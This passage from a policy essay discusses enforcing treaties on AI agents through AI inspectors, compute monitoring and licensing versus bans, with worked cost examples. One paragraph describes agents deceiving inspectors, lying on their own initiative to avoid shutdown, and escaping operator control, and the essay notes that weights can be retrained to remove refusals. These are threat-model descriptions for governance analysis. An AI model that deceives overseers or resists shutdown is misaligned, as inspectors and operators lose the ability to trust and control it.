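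AI inspectors might also protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a system, trusted by both countries, that could examine confidential data and report only whether someone had broken the rules. They say this depends on favourable progress in AI. Each government would also have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the system.

A service that reads records can't help much if a violator falsifies them or hides the computer. The service could look for undeclared sites by comparing chip sales, electricity use and payments. But as War on the Rocks points out, better analysis also reveals more about things inspectors weren't looking for, which might make governments less willing to share the data.

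The agents might also resist discovery. Unlike a banned drug, an agent could help its operator deceive inspectors. It might do so without being told to, because it can't complete its task if inspectors shut it down. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models sometimes lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. If an agent escaped its operator's control, threatening the operator with a fine or prison would no longer affect what the agent did.

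Developers could try to train AI systems to refuse to break the treaty. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Someone with a model's weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

Lawful services would have a large advantage over illegal agents because they could use far more computing power. Whether that is enough depends on the kind of attack. A thousand services might find and fix a software flaw before one agent could exploit it, but they couldn't undo the release of a biological weapon.

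### Licensing agents instead of banning them

A government could also tax agents, as some economists recommend for drugs, or license people to run them. The licence could require the operator to keep records, carry insurance, limit the agent's spending and name a person responsible for the agent.

Licensing would greatly reduce the evasion gain, because violators would have a better lawful alternative. Suppose the licence, insurance and audits cost our spare-parts company $0.5 million a year. It would make $10.1 million with a licensed agent, compared with $9.8 million with an illegal one after spending $0.8 million to hide it. The company would lose $0.3 million by breaking the law, even if nobody caught it. The same is true in the version where delay is costly and a ban would have created an evasion gain of $5.1 million. Evasion would become profitable for this company if the licensing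 requirements cost more than the $0.8 million it takes to hide the agent.

A licensing law would also be easier for inspectors to enforce than a ban, which would require them to decide whether a system was an agent or a service. Many borderline operators would buy a licence to be safe, so inspectors would have to make that decision less often.

Some proposals for international agreements already combine licences with bans, though they apply them to training. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations and ban those above 10^27. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which these two proposals start to require a licence.

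Licensing makes sense only if society can tolerate some agents. A licensed agent could still cause a disaster, and companies that depended on licences would lobby against stricter rules. But a government could license ordinary agents and ban only the most capable ones. If each banned agent needed 10,000 chips, enforcing the ban would mean inspecting about 1,000 sites instead of a million.
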